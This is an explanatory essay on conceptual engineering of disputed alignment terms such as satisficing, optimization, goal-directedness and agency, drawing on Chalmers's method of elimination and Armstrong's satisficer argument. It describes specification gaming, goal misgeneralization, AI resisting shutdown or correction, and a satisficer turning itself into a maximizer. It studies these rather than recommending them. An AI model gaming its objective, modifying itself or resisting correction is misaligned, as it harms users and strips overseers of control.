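# Conceptual engineering of disputed alignment terms: satisficing, optimization, goal-directedness and agency

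## What is conceptual engineering, and which alignment terms might need it?

Conceptual engineering is the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts, including the repair of old ones. Philosophers have tried it on "truth", "belief", "woman" and many other words. AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. Alignment researchers rely heavily on the words "satisficing", "optimization", "goal-directedness" and "agency", but they do not all use them in the same way. For example, two researchers can agree about everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

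Even the field's name, "AI alignment", has several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort its uses into three ideals. Some people call an AI aligned if it reliably does the task they give it. Others call it aligned if its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends. Those who fear that a very capable AI might seize control call a system misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. These ideals can conflict. Training a language model to make up fewer facts looks like progress to someone worried about misinformation, but someone worried about takeover may object that it makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

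That definition of misalignment contains the word "optimizes", so applying it requires a view about what optimizing is. The usual argument for expecting danger uses the other disputed words too. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarize it in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), more capable systems will have more agency (roughly, they will take long series of actions towards distant goals without supervision), and their goals will then probably conflict with human flourishing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats goal-directedness as one of three "pillars" of agency. A dispute about one of these words therefore tends to lead to disputes about the related ones.

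### Words, concepts and things

A word is a string of sounds or letters that may refer to a thing or class of things in the world. The word expresses a concept, which is roughly a way of thinking about what the word refers to. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) show why we need to distinguish all three. "Pegasus" has a meaning, though there is no winged horse for it to refer to. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, yet a reader can be surprised to learn this, so the two names must express different concepts of him. Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract meanings, but the answer makes little difference to the present subject.

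The difference between changing a concept and changing a belief matters. Eklund insists in *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy* that revising a theory of some subject does not necessarily revise the concept. Suppose an engineer opens up a thermostat, finds a memory chip inside, and therefore starts to call the device goal-directed. The engineer has learned something about thermostats. A colleague who proposes that "goal-directed" should from now on require a memory is proposing a change to the concept, without having learned anything new about any device.

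One word can also carry several concepts. Linguists call this polysemy when the meanings are related, and homonymy when they only share a spelling, as with the "ball" that people kick and the "ball" at which they dance. The alignment terms are polysemous, which makes them harder to handle because related meanings are easy to confuse. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) accuse the AI field of benefiting from this confusion. In their account, researchers and companies use familiar words like "agent" or "reasoning" for the human associations, then retreat to a narrow technical definition when someone objects. Their complaint is about the gap between technical and everyday meanings, whereas the disputes over "satisficing" and "optimization" are mostly between different technical meanings. "Agency" has both problems. *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses*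 makes it the central example of a fuzzy term in the field, and recommends that people state a working definition whenever they use such a term and improve the definition over time.

### Designing, implementing and evaluating a concept

The philosopher David Chalmers arrives at the definition at the head of this section by looking up what engineers do and applying that to concepts (*What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, 2020). Designing a concept means specifying it, by giving a definition, giving a set of model cases, or stating which inferences it licenses. Evaluating it means finding out how well it does the jobs people want it for. Implementing it means using it, and then getting other people to use it too. These activities overlap, as they do in bridge-building, where an engineer inspects the old bridge before designing repairs and construction usually forces some redesign.

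In alignment research, design is the easy part, and many people have already written definitions of "optimizer". Evaluation takes more work, since a definition has to handle awkward cases and prove useful for something. Most proposals fail at implementation, when other people have to adopt the definition. Chalmers says he has occasionally got colleagues to adopt a term, mostly technical terms in small academic communities, but has failed much more often. *Conceptual economics contra conceptual engineering* (2026) uses this difficulty to object to the whole idea of engineering concepts, arguing that people sustain concepts by continual shared labour and that no engineer can design them from outside it. The objection seems strongest against hopes of reforming ordinary speech. It is weaker against the more modest practice of writing a clear definition, testing it on cases and using it in one's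 own papers, because that practice is part of the shared labour.

Chalmers draws two further distinctions. The first is between building a new concept and repairing an old one. The philosopher Miranda Fricker built a new concept, "epistemic injustice", which is the wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers, such as when a listener disbelieves them out of prejudice. People who revise the concept of truth because it generates paradoxes are repairing an old one. Anyone repairing a concept has to say what was wrong with it, while anyone introducing a new one has to say what need existing concepts didn't meet.

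The other distinction is between same-word engineering, which gives an old word a new meaning, and different-word engineering, which gives the new meaning its own word. Chalmers thinks the choice makes no difference in pure theory, because anything that can be said one way can be said the other. In practice it matters a lot, because old words carry prestige and established roles. The law and the culture attach a great deal to "marriage", for example, and couples who got "civil unions" instead did not get all of it. But giving an old word an extra meaning causes confusion, especially in theoretical work, and existing users will resist the change. New words avoid much of the confusion but are hard to get anyone to adopt.

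Same-word engineering also invites an objection that the philosopher Peter Strawson made in 1963, that it changes the subject instead of solving the problem. A different-word engineer can admit to changing the subject and argue that the new subject is worth having. A middle course is to add a qualifier to the old word, which keeps a visible link to it while marking the difference. The philosopher Ned Block, who thought "consciousness" ran several things together, did this with "access consciousness". In alignment, *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* takes the different-word route. It proposes "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its makers or users intend, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for working out which goals would be good.

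Philosophers practised conceptual engineering before it had that name. In 1950 Rudolf Carnap described "explication", which the version quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* defines as turning an inexact concept into an exact one. Astronomers did this in 2006 when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. Carnap's aims were scientific, but Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, brought in political ones. She asked what purposes we want the concepts of gender and race to serve, and proposed definitions meant to help fight injustice. According to de Donato-Rodríguez (2025), in *Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering*, Richard Creath used the phrase "conceptual engineering" in 1990, writing about Carnap. Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language* (2018) then made it a busy field. Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *A Guided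 Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, say that someone who has found a defective concept can live with it, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have already applied conceptual engineering to a related term, asking what "AI safety" ought to mean. They observe that the concept people think they are using can differ from the one that guides what they do. Many researchers would accept that AI safety covers all work aimed at reducing harm from AI, yet they often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini then identify two purposes for the concept: explaining what unites the field's central projects and helping to reduce harm. They compare three candidate concepts and conclude that the broad one serves both purposes best.

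Their procedure is a good model, but their argument about harm is weaker. They compare imagined research communities and stipulate that the winning one ranks projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent. Only evidence about real communities could show whether a broader definition would lead them to behave like that. The claim that a better definition of "agency" would speed up alignment research needs the same kind of evidence.

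### Utility, policies and maximizers

Researchers state many of the competing definitions in the language of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes more preferred. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome will follow from an action, it needs some way of weighing the possibilities. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

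EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o ranges over the outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of o given a, and U(o) is the utility of o.

For example, a news app might have to show a reader either a sober article or a lurid one. The reader may click and be glad, click and regret it, or not click. The utilities below represent how good each outcome is for the reader.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability if sober | Probability if lurid |
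|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, is glad | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Clicks, regrets it | −5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Does not click | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The sober article has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) + 0.6 × 0 = 2.5. The lurid one has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) + 0.3 × 0 = −2. Each figure is the average utility the app could expect over a great many readers like this one.

The size of the numbers means nothing by itself. If someone doubled every utility in the table and then added 100, the sober article would still rank higher, and the order of every other pair of options would stay the same. But only the sober article meets a threshold of 2 on the original scale, while both options would meet it on the new one. Anyone who defines "good enough" by a threshold therefore has to specify its scale.

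A *policy* is a rule, possibly involving chance, that specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face. "Always show the sober article" is a policy, and so is "toss a fair coin each time", whose expected utility here is 0.25, halfway between 2.5 and −2. Researchers often compare policies instead of single actions because a system that acts thousands of times a day may take actions that look harmless individually but are harmful together.

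A *maximizer* is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility. With the utilities in the table, a maximizer shows the sober article. The definition causes trouble partly because it doesn't require the agent to have a utility function written down inside it; an observer might merely find that its choices fit one. It also causes trouble because no real machine can work out every consequence of every option, so actual systems can at best approximate a maximizer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* still counts an approximate maximizer as an agent.

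The definition also doesn't require the utility to be good for anyone. Suppose the company cannot measure regret, so it counts clicks instead. It gives the app a utility of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The sober article now scores 0.4 and the lurid one 0.7, so the app shows the lurid one, and it is just as much a maximizer as before. Clicks here are a *proxy objective*, a goal that the system pursues in place of what people want and that can differ from it. In this case, switching to the lurid article lowers the reader's expected utility by 4.5 units per showing. Jha and colleagues note that critics call real recommender systems that maximize click rate misaligned with values such as truthfulness, even though these systems may work just as their designers wished.

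A proxy can diverge from its purpose in more than one way. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes specification gaming, in which a system meets its given objective by an unintended route, from goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps pursuing an objective it learned in training when circumstances change and that objective no longer fits. The click-driven app is a simple case of specification gaming. An app would show goal misgeneralization if it was trained only on commuters, came to favour short articles, and kept serving them to people on holiday who wanted something long.

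Either way, maximizing harder can make things worse. Given ten thousand headlines, the click-driven app will pick the one that gets the most clicks, regardless of whether the reader regrets clicking. This is why some alignment researchers would like to build systems that stop at "good enough", and why others want to know whether a given system is maximizing, or pursuing anything at all.

### Four awkward cases

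A factory machine gets one unit of utility for each paperclip it makes, up to a hundred, and nothing for any more. It is a capped maximizer, which means a maximizer whose utility stops rising once it reaches a target. It still picks whichever option has the highest expected utility, so it might count the hundred paperclips again and again in case it has miscounted. Is it a satisficer?

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl settles at the lowest point, and returns there if pushed. A physicist can describe that point as the minimum of a mathematical function. Is the ball optimizing, even though nothing in it compares one position with another?

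A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows. The old mechanical kind does this with only a strip of metal that bends and works a switch. Is the thermostat goal-directed?

Is a chatbot an agent? It does nothing until someone types a message, and then it writes a reply, which might be a recipe or a plan for the next six months of the user's life. If the same model is connected to a browser and a credit card, it may start booking flights.

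## How can we tell whether a dispute is only about words, and what makes a revised term better?

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, argue about whether a chatbot is an agent. They have read the same logs and make the same predictions about what it will do tomorrow, so they seem to disagree only about the word "agent". Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* takes the classic example of such an argument from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing from the squirrel's north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left. James thought that once people made this distinction, they had nothing left to argue about.

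Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as "broadly verbal" when it arises wholly from the parties' disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the sentence. A narrower definition would require the parties to be making different claims with the same words, but that would exclude cases like one that Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, borrows from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. A German speaker who thinks the English "billion" means a million million, as "Billion" does in German, denies it. Both intend the ordinary English meaning, so they contradict each other and the German speaker is wrong, even though they agree about how many people there are.

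Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence. Ana and Ben's dispute over "The chatbot is an agent" is factual if Ben believes that the chatbot starts itself up at night to send emails and Ana doesn't. Disputes can also be partly verbal, and agreement can be verbal too, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

### The method of elimination

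People often cannot define the words they use, so asking them for definitions may not get far. Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't need any, the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is not itself verbal and helps to explain the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal, or at least there is a real dispute close by. If there is none, it is wholly verbal, apart from an exception for very basic concepts.

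The explanation in the second step must not depend on what the banned word means. Ana and Ben might disagree about how some standards body defines "agent". Looking up the definition might end their argument, but only by telling them what the word means.

If they ban "agent", "agency" and "agentic", the argument could go several ways. They may find that they agree about everything, including that the chatbot does nothing until someone types and that it can write a six-month plan. In that case, they disagreed only about the word "agent", which Ana reserves for systems that start acting by themselves, and they can drop the dispute unless they care about the word for its own sake.

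Or the disagreement may remain. Suppose Ana and Ben would both call the version with a browser and a credit card an agent if it kept trying when something went wrong. Ben expects that if an airline's website rejects the card, the model will look for another way to pay without being told to. Ana expects it to stop and report the failure. They can now test this by giving the model a card that the website will reject.

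Part of the dispute may also remain. Suppose they run the experiment and the model keeps trying, but Ana still won't call it an agent because she thinks an agent needs goals that last from one conversation to the next. Ben agrees that it has no such goals but doesn't think an agent needs them. They have settled the factual question, and their remaining dispute is verbal. If they weren't sure of that, they could repeat the procedure and ban the next suspicious word, here probably "goal".

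Chalmers has a special version for questions of the form "What is X?", which he thinks are especially prone to verbal disputes. He bans X and gives each side's answer its own subscript. For example, one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. These become freedom₁ and freedom₂. If the philosophers still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have a real dispute. If they agree about what each kind is worth and what it makes possible, their dispute was verbal.

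The same method works for the ball in the bowl. Let optimization₁ be searching through options and choosing among them by some criterion, and let optimization₂ be reliably ending up in the same few states from many starting points. Both sides can agree that the ball does optimization₂ but not optimization₁. They may still disagree about which of the two would make an AI dangerous, but that dispute is about AI rather than the word "optimization". Subscripts would also help in the 2011 argument over whether satisficers turn into maximizers, by making clear which kind of satisficer each side had in mind.

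If people agree on all the properties of the two but still ask which is *really* optimization, Chalmers thinks they can only be asking how people use the word, which is a matter for linguists and surveys. He finds it fetishistic to care about more than that. He advises that we stop asking what X is, decide what role we want X to play, and see what can play it. He expects most philosophical words to have several useful concepts, suited to different roles.

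Chalmers admits that the method is a rule of thumb. It requires judging whether the remaining dispute is verbal, which is the very thing in question, and it sometimes finds a real dispute alongside a wholly verbal one. It can also fail when no other words can express the disagreement. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could agree on every nonmoral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. Their disagreement doesn't seem to be verbal, yet they cannot state it without moral vocabulary. Chalmers calls concepts that cannot be replaced in this way "bedrock" and suggests "ought", "conscious" and "exists" as candidates.

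Cohnitz objects that this is too lenient on philosophers, since most of their disputes involve fundamental notions. He adapts an example from Chalmers in which humans see two apples on a table and count two objects, while Martians count three because they include the pair. If each species has its own primitive concept of existence, they are talking past one another, but they cannot discover this by introducing new vocabulary.

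The alignment terms are probably not bedrock, since researchers can describe searching, remembering and acting without them. The exception is "agent" as used by someone who thinks that agents must be conscious. An argument with that person about the chatbot may turn out to be about whether it is conscious, and the method would then be of little further help.

### Taboo and precization

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published a similar method in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), three years before Chalmers's paper. He named it after a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Once they stop using the word "sound", Albert turns out to mean acoustic vibrations and Barry auditory experiences, so they don't disagree.

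Yudkowsky also uses the ban to expose false agreement. He guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, and then congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term, they might find that their predictions were very different.

His rule is stricter than Chalmers's in one respect. He warns against replacing a word with an invented one, which a subscripted term appears to be. He wants people to describe what a thing visibly does and what goes on inside it. For "goal-directed", behavioural definitions cover only the first, and mechanistic definitions cover the second. Subscripts are more convenient in a long discussion, but people can start arguing about optimization₁ as if they all knew what it meant.

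The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess kept the disputed word and made it more precise, which he called "precization". From the 1930s he gave people questionnaires to find out which expressions they treated as meaning the same. Radler, in *Arne Naess' Meta-Philosophy*, quotes his definition of "more precise than". If I(a) is the set of interpretations of an expression a, then a is more precise than b when

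I(a) ⊂ I(b) and I(a) ≠ ∅

An expression a is more precise than b if every interpretation of a is also an interpretation of b, b has at least one interpretation that a lacks, and a has at least one interpretation. A vague expression T₀ can therefore branch into T₁ and T₂, and each of those can branch again. For example, if T₀ is "The thermostat has a goal", T₁ could be "The thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees after disturbances" and T₂ could be "The thermostat contains a representation of 20 degrees that guides its switching". Both are more precise than T₀, but neither is more precise than the other, because neither set of interpretations contains the other. We therefore can't choose between them on precision alone.

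### Arguments about words that are worth having

Sometimes people know that they are arguing about a word and have good reason to carry on. New York charges a sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches, and its tax bulletin counts burritos as sandwiches. Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, points out that two legislators could agree completely about how cooks make burritos and still disagree about whether to call them sandwiches. Neither has misunderstood the other, as two people would if one said "bank" to mean a financial institution and the other thought of a riverbank. Kocurek thinks the legislators have different plans for using the word, and that people can disagree about plans even when they agree on all the facts.

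Chalmers makes the same allowance. Whether something counts as murder or marriage can change a person's life, and calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" affects how people feel about it. If a law required a licence to run an AI agent, the outcome of Ana and Ben's argument about the chatbot could decide whether its owner was breaking the law, even if they agreed about everything the chatbot did.

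David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call arguments of this kind metalinguistic negotiations. Their paper *Metalinguistic Negotiation* describes the speakers as negotiating how to use their words, which concepts to employ or where to draw a vague line, rather than asserting conflicting claims. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) begins with the philosopher R. M. Hare's example of a missionary who meets cannibals. Both use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to different people and actions. Philosophers have often argued that since two such speakers really disagree, they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reply that the speakers could mean different things and be disagreeing about how to use the word.

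Marques objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. Even if that is right, some arguments about words can still be worth having. But the people arguing need reasons to prefer one meaning to another, so they need some standard for judging meanings.

### Standards for a better concept

Carnap gave four standards for judging an explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it for the purpose at hand. It should also be more exact and fruitful, which for Carnap meant allowing people to state more general laws. The fourth standard is simplicity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that it only decides between candidates that already do well on the other three. Carnap often used formal methods in his own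 explications, but Brun (2016) notes that he did not require them in general.

These standards can conflict. Chalmers quotes Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish even though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael's use of "fish" is closer to what sailors meant by the word, but the zoologists' use is more fruitful, because knowing that an animal is a fish in their sense tells us much more about its body and ancestry.

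Suppose someone proposes that a system is optimizing whenever it moves towards the minimum of some mathematical function. This definition is exact and simple, but it includes the ball in the bowl and every stone that rolls downhill. It is fruitful in physics, but it is little help in predicting what an AI will do when someone tries to turn it off. The right balance between these standards therefore depends on what people want the concept for.

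Haslanger started from that question in her work on gender and race. Her approach, called ameliorative analysis, can favour a concept that differs from what people now mean. In Chalmers's example, someone who thinks the term "free will" helps people to judge actions has a reason to attach it to freedom₁, which people can have. Someone who thinks the term mainly serves to justify harsh punishment has a reason to attach it to freedom₂, and then to say that nobody has free will. By the same reasoning, a court deciding who is liable for a chatbot's purchases and a laboratory deciding which models to monitor might benefit from using different definitions of "agent".

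A related approach is to judge a concept by its function. Kazankov (2025), in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, compares this to judging the design of a hammer, which requires knowing that hammers are for hitting things. He identifies a word's function with the effects that chiefly motivate a group to keep using it. These effects don't have to be good or even real, since people also keep amulets for luck. If companies keep the word "agent" because it makes their software sound human, as some critics say, then that effect is part of the word's function for them. Kazankov allows people to criticise a function, so knowing a word's function doesn't settle whether its users should keep it.

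If a word doesn't refer to what its users want it to refer to, he would also abandon it only when that is clearly more feasible than adapting its meaning, and when the disadvantages of keeping it outweigh the advantages.

### Does revision change the subject?

Strawson objected to Carnap that if people are puzzled by an ordinary concept, replacing it with a scientific one leaves them as puzzled as before. Suppose a journalist asks whether chatbots have goals, and a researcher defines "goal" as a number stored in a certain part of memory, finds no such number and answers "no". The journalist has learned something about the chatbots' memory but may be no closer to answering the original question.

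One reply is that a revised concept keeps the old subject if it keeps the old function. Kazankov lists Haslanger, Sundell and Amie Thomasson among those who use function in this way, and Jared Riggs among the sceptics about what functions can explain. The reply seems to depend on how finely we describe the function. Many definitions of "goal" keep the subject if the term's function is to predict behaviour, but far fewer do if its function is to predict behaviour in the way that we predict one another's.

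Chalmers's approach suggests another reply, that we need not worry about whether the subject has changed. If people wanted the word "goal" to explain why some machines keep trying after a setback, and the new concept lets them explain it, they have what they wanted. A third reply is that a word with several meanings may never have had a single subject to change. This seems a good defence of revising "optimization" in technical papers, where researchers already use it in several ways. It is a weaker defence of revising "goal" in a newspaper, where readers will take the word in its everyday sense.

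Even a harmless change of subject can make an argument invalid. Someone might show that advanced AI will be goal-directed in a new, weaker sense, and then cite an older argument that goal-directed systems resist being shut down, which relies on a stronger sense. This is equivocation, where a word changes meaning between steps of an argument. To avoid it, they would have to show that systems that are goal-directed in the new sense also resist being shut down.

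### Why choosing a concept can be harder than the original question

In *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics*, McPherson and Plunkett (2022) argue that choosing a good concept of free will is generally no easier than finding out whether we have free will, because choosing a concept means deciding what we *ought* to do, and such questions are notoriously hard.

To say that a revised term is better, we need a standard. Some standards are obviously bad, such as one that recommends that physicists use "electron" to mean breath mints. But if we judge our standards by other standards of our own, we risk reasoning in a circle. Even if we avoid that problem and choose familiar ideas like justice or moral obligation, people disagree about those as much as they do about free will. For example, McPherson and Plunkett remark that if a newspaper reported that moral theorists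 had *discovered* that early abortion is permissible, most readers would blame the newspaper.

Even if we agree on a standard for choosing between definitions, applying it may lead back to the question we were trying to avoid. To choose between a strict and a loose definition of "torture", we would probably have to work out what rights people have and how institutions should protect them, which philosophers were already debating when they argued about torture.

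McPherson and Plunkett object to judging concepts only by how well they serve our goals, because goals can be confused or objectionable and people disagree about whether goals are the right standard. They still think that some cases are fairly easy, such as the case for dropping certain slurs, and that people can make progress on particular questions without first settling the foundational ones.

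Alignment researchers may be able to avoid some of the difficulty by agreeing on a narrow purpose, such as using "goal-directed" to pick out the systems that will resist correction. They could then judge definitions by how well they serve that purpose, without settling what justice is. But they would have to know which systems will resist correction, and many of them wanted a definition of "goal-directed" to help them predict that. They could at least start by testing candidate definitions on systems whose behaviour they have already observed.

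## What does "satisficing" mean, and do satisficers turn into maximizers?

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations that maximizing requires, and suggested that they simplify instead. In his example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000.

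Psychologists call the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable an aspiration level. In Simon's model, this level rises when people find good options easily and falls when they struggle to find them, so a seller who gets only low offers will eventually settle for less. Simon called this principle vague and did not give an exact rule for it. He also admitted that his model often cannot predict what someone will choose. A chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without looking for another, so predicting the move requires knowing which moves the player will examine first, and nobody had a theory of that.

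Looking for a good option instead of the best one can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ ways to play sixteen moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a chess game. When he looked only for a clearly good move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two such positions.

Simon used the word "satisfice" in a 1956 follow-up paper, where he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not generally optimize. A *search satisficer* examines options in turn and takes the first one above a threshold.

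A search satisficer can behave exactly like a maximizer if its threshold is right. Suppose the house seller knows that tomorrow is the last day, and that tomorrow's only offer is equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000. Waiting would bring $16,000 on average, so a seller who wants the most money on average should accept anything above $16,000 today. Simon worked out the general rule in an appendix, but he argued that real sellers don't know the probabilities, so they start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

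Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, found that researchers since Simon have split into two largely separate traditions. In one, they study problems with known options and odds, where satisficing usually does worse than optimizing. In the other, they study problems where nobody can list all the outcomes or calculate the best choice, and where satisficing can beat more complex methods.

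### Ethics, planning and slot machines

Consequentialists usually hold that we must do whatever has the best consequences. That seems to make a trip to the cinema wrong whenever the money would do more good elsewhere. In a 1984 symposium with Philip Pettit, Michael Slote proposed that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, points out that this is far from Simon's idea of stopping a search early, which can be a sensible way to get the most value overall. Slote allowed people to choose a worse option even when they knew a better one was available.

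Slote's critics argue that this allows too much. In a case from Tim Mulgan, a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. You could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag in front of it, or by shooting a bystander called Bob so that he falls onto the track. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, so if 90% of the best result is good enough, you may shoot him.

Chappell tries to block such cases by limiting the effort that morality can demand. People who go beyond the limit must do as much good as they can with the effort they put in. Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), replies with a case in which helping would be so burdensome that you may do nothing. If shooting Bob then takes slightly less effort than pushing the sandbag, Chappell's rule permits the murder. *When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* proposes instead that the ratio of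 good done to burden should be high enough.

In automated planning, programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. An optimal planner must guarantee that its plan minimizes a chosen measure, such as distance, while a satisficing planner may return any valid plan. If a robot has to deliver a parcel, a ten-mile route and a forty-mile route are both valid. The satisficing planner may still look for short routes, but it doesn't guarantee finding the shortest. Simon made a similar point in 1955, that a planner could treat a minimum payoff as one more constraint on a feasible plan and ignore whether a better plan existed.

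Machine learning researchers study satisficing in *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses between machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. Researchers normally measure its *regret*, which is how much less it earns on average than it would by always playing the best machine. In satisficing bandits, they measure the shortfall from a threshold instead. With a threshold S and an average reward r, the loss from one play is

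max{S − r, 0}

which is the form in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026). Suppose three machines pay 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on average and the threshold is 0.5. Playing either of the first two costs nothing, and playing the third costs 0.2 each time. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) describes an attraction of this measure: if at least one machine beats the threshold and the payouts don't change over time, some learners keep their total loss below a fixed amount however long they play. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) proves a similar result for wireless networks, with a threshold for average data throughput.

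Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a learner closer to Simon's. It scores each machine by subtracting the threshold from the machine's average payout, then multiplying the result by the machine's share of past plays. Suppose machine A has had 90% of the plays and averaged 0.4, while machine B has had 10% and averaged 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, A scores 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09 and B scores 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02, so the learner tries B, the less familiar machine. With a threshold of 0.2, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.01, so it stays with A. If no machine can reach the threshold, the learner never settles on one, but adjusting the threshold based on experience reduced its regret.

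Shinriki and colleagues also define an "optimal" threshold halfway between the average payouts of the best and second-best machines, which is 0.7 in the example with three machines. Only the best machine meets this threshold, so satisficing is then equivalent to optimization, as they note.

| Use | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's account of people | They take the first option that meets the aspiration level | The order of the options, and exactly how the level adjusts |
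| Slote's ethics | Any act with good enough consequences is permissible | How good is good enough, and which permissible act to choose |
| Automated planning | The plan reaches the goal | The plan's cost, and how the planner searches |
| Bandit learning | Falling below the threshold is a loss, and exceeding it earns nothing extra | Where to set the threshold, and which of the passing machines to play |

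### Armstrong's argument

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a machine that stops at "good enough" may be no safer than a maximizer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. Suppose it gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a target of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is an *expected-utility satisficer*, for which any policy whose expected utility reaches the threshold is acceptable. Armstrong's argument that it will turn into a maximizer goes roughly as follows:

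1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. A satisficer with the same utility function sometimes makes a different one.
2. So, unless others punish the agent for being a maximizer, expected utility is at least as high with a maximizer in charge as with a satisficer.
3. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it could therefore also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the job to that.
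4. If the plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, turning into a maximizer is the easier way.

He concluded that unless programmers find a very good way to forbid this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

The first three steps show only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the satisficer, which is weaker than the "want" in Armstrong's title. One commenter asked why an agent that already expected to reach its target would bother. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the target, while staying a satisficer might not. The fourth step assumes that the agent prefers easy routes, but the definition of an expected-utility satisficer includes no such preference. Another commenter noted that a search satisficer would behave this way if it happened to examine easy options first. In that case, the conclusion depends on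 the order of its search.

### A tiny chance of a great many paperclips

Several commenters thought that Armstrong had the wrong agent in mind. One of them wrote down two formulas, in which x is the number of paperclips and E means the expected value:

- min(E[x], 9) takes the average number of paperclips first and then ignores anything above 9.
- E[min(x, 9)] ignores any paperclips after the ninth in each outcome, and then takes the average.

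The first describes an expected-utility satisficer and the second a capped maximizer. They look alike, but they evaluate a gamble differently if it offers a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise none.

The gamble's expected number of paperclips is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰¹ = 10. So min(E[x], 9) gives it a score of 9, the same as nine paperclips for certain, and the expected-utility satisficer is indifferent between them. The capped maximizer counts at most nine paperclips from any outcome, so it gives the gamble a score of only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and chooses the certain nine.

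Simon's 1955 rule also rejects the gamble, but for a different reason. It requires *every* possible outcome of an option to be satisfactory, and nearly every outcome of this gamble produces no paperclips. The bandit papers define their thresholds by average reward, so their satisficers resemble Armstrong's in this respect.

### The game show

The commenter BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer, has a target of 9 paperclips and goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

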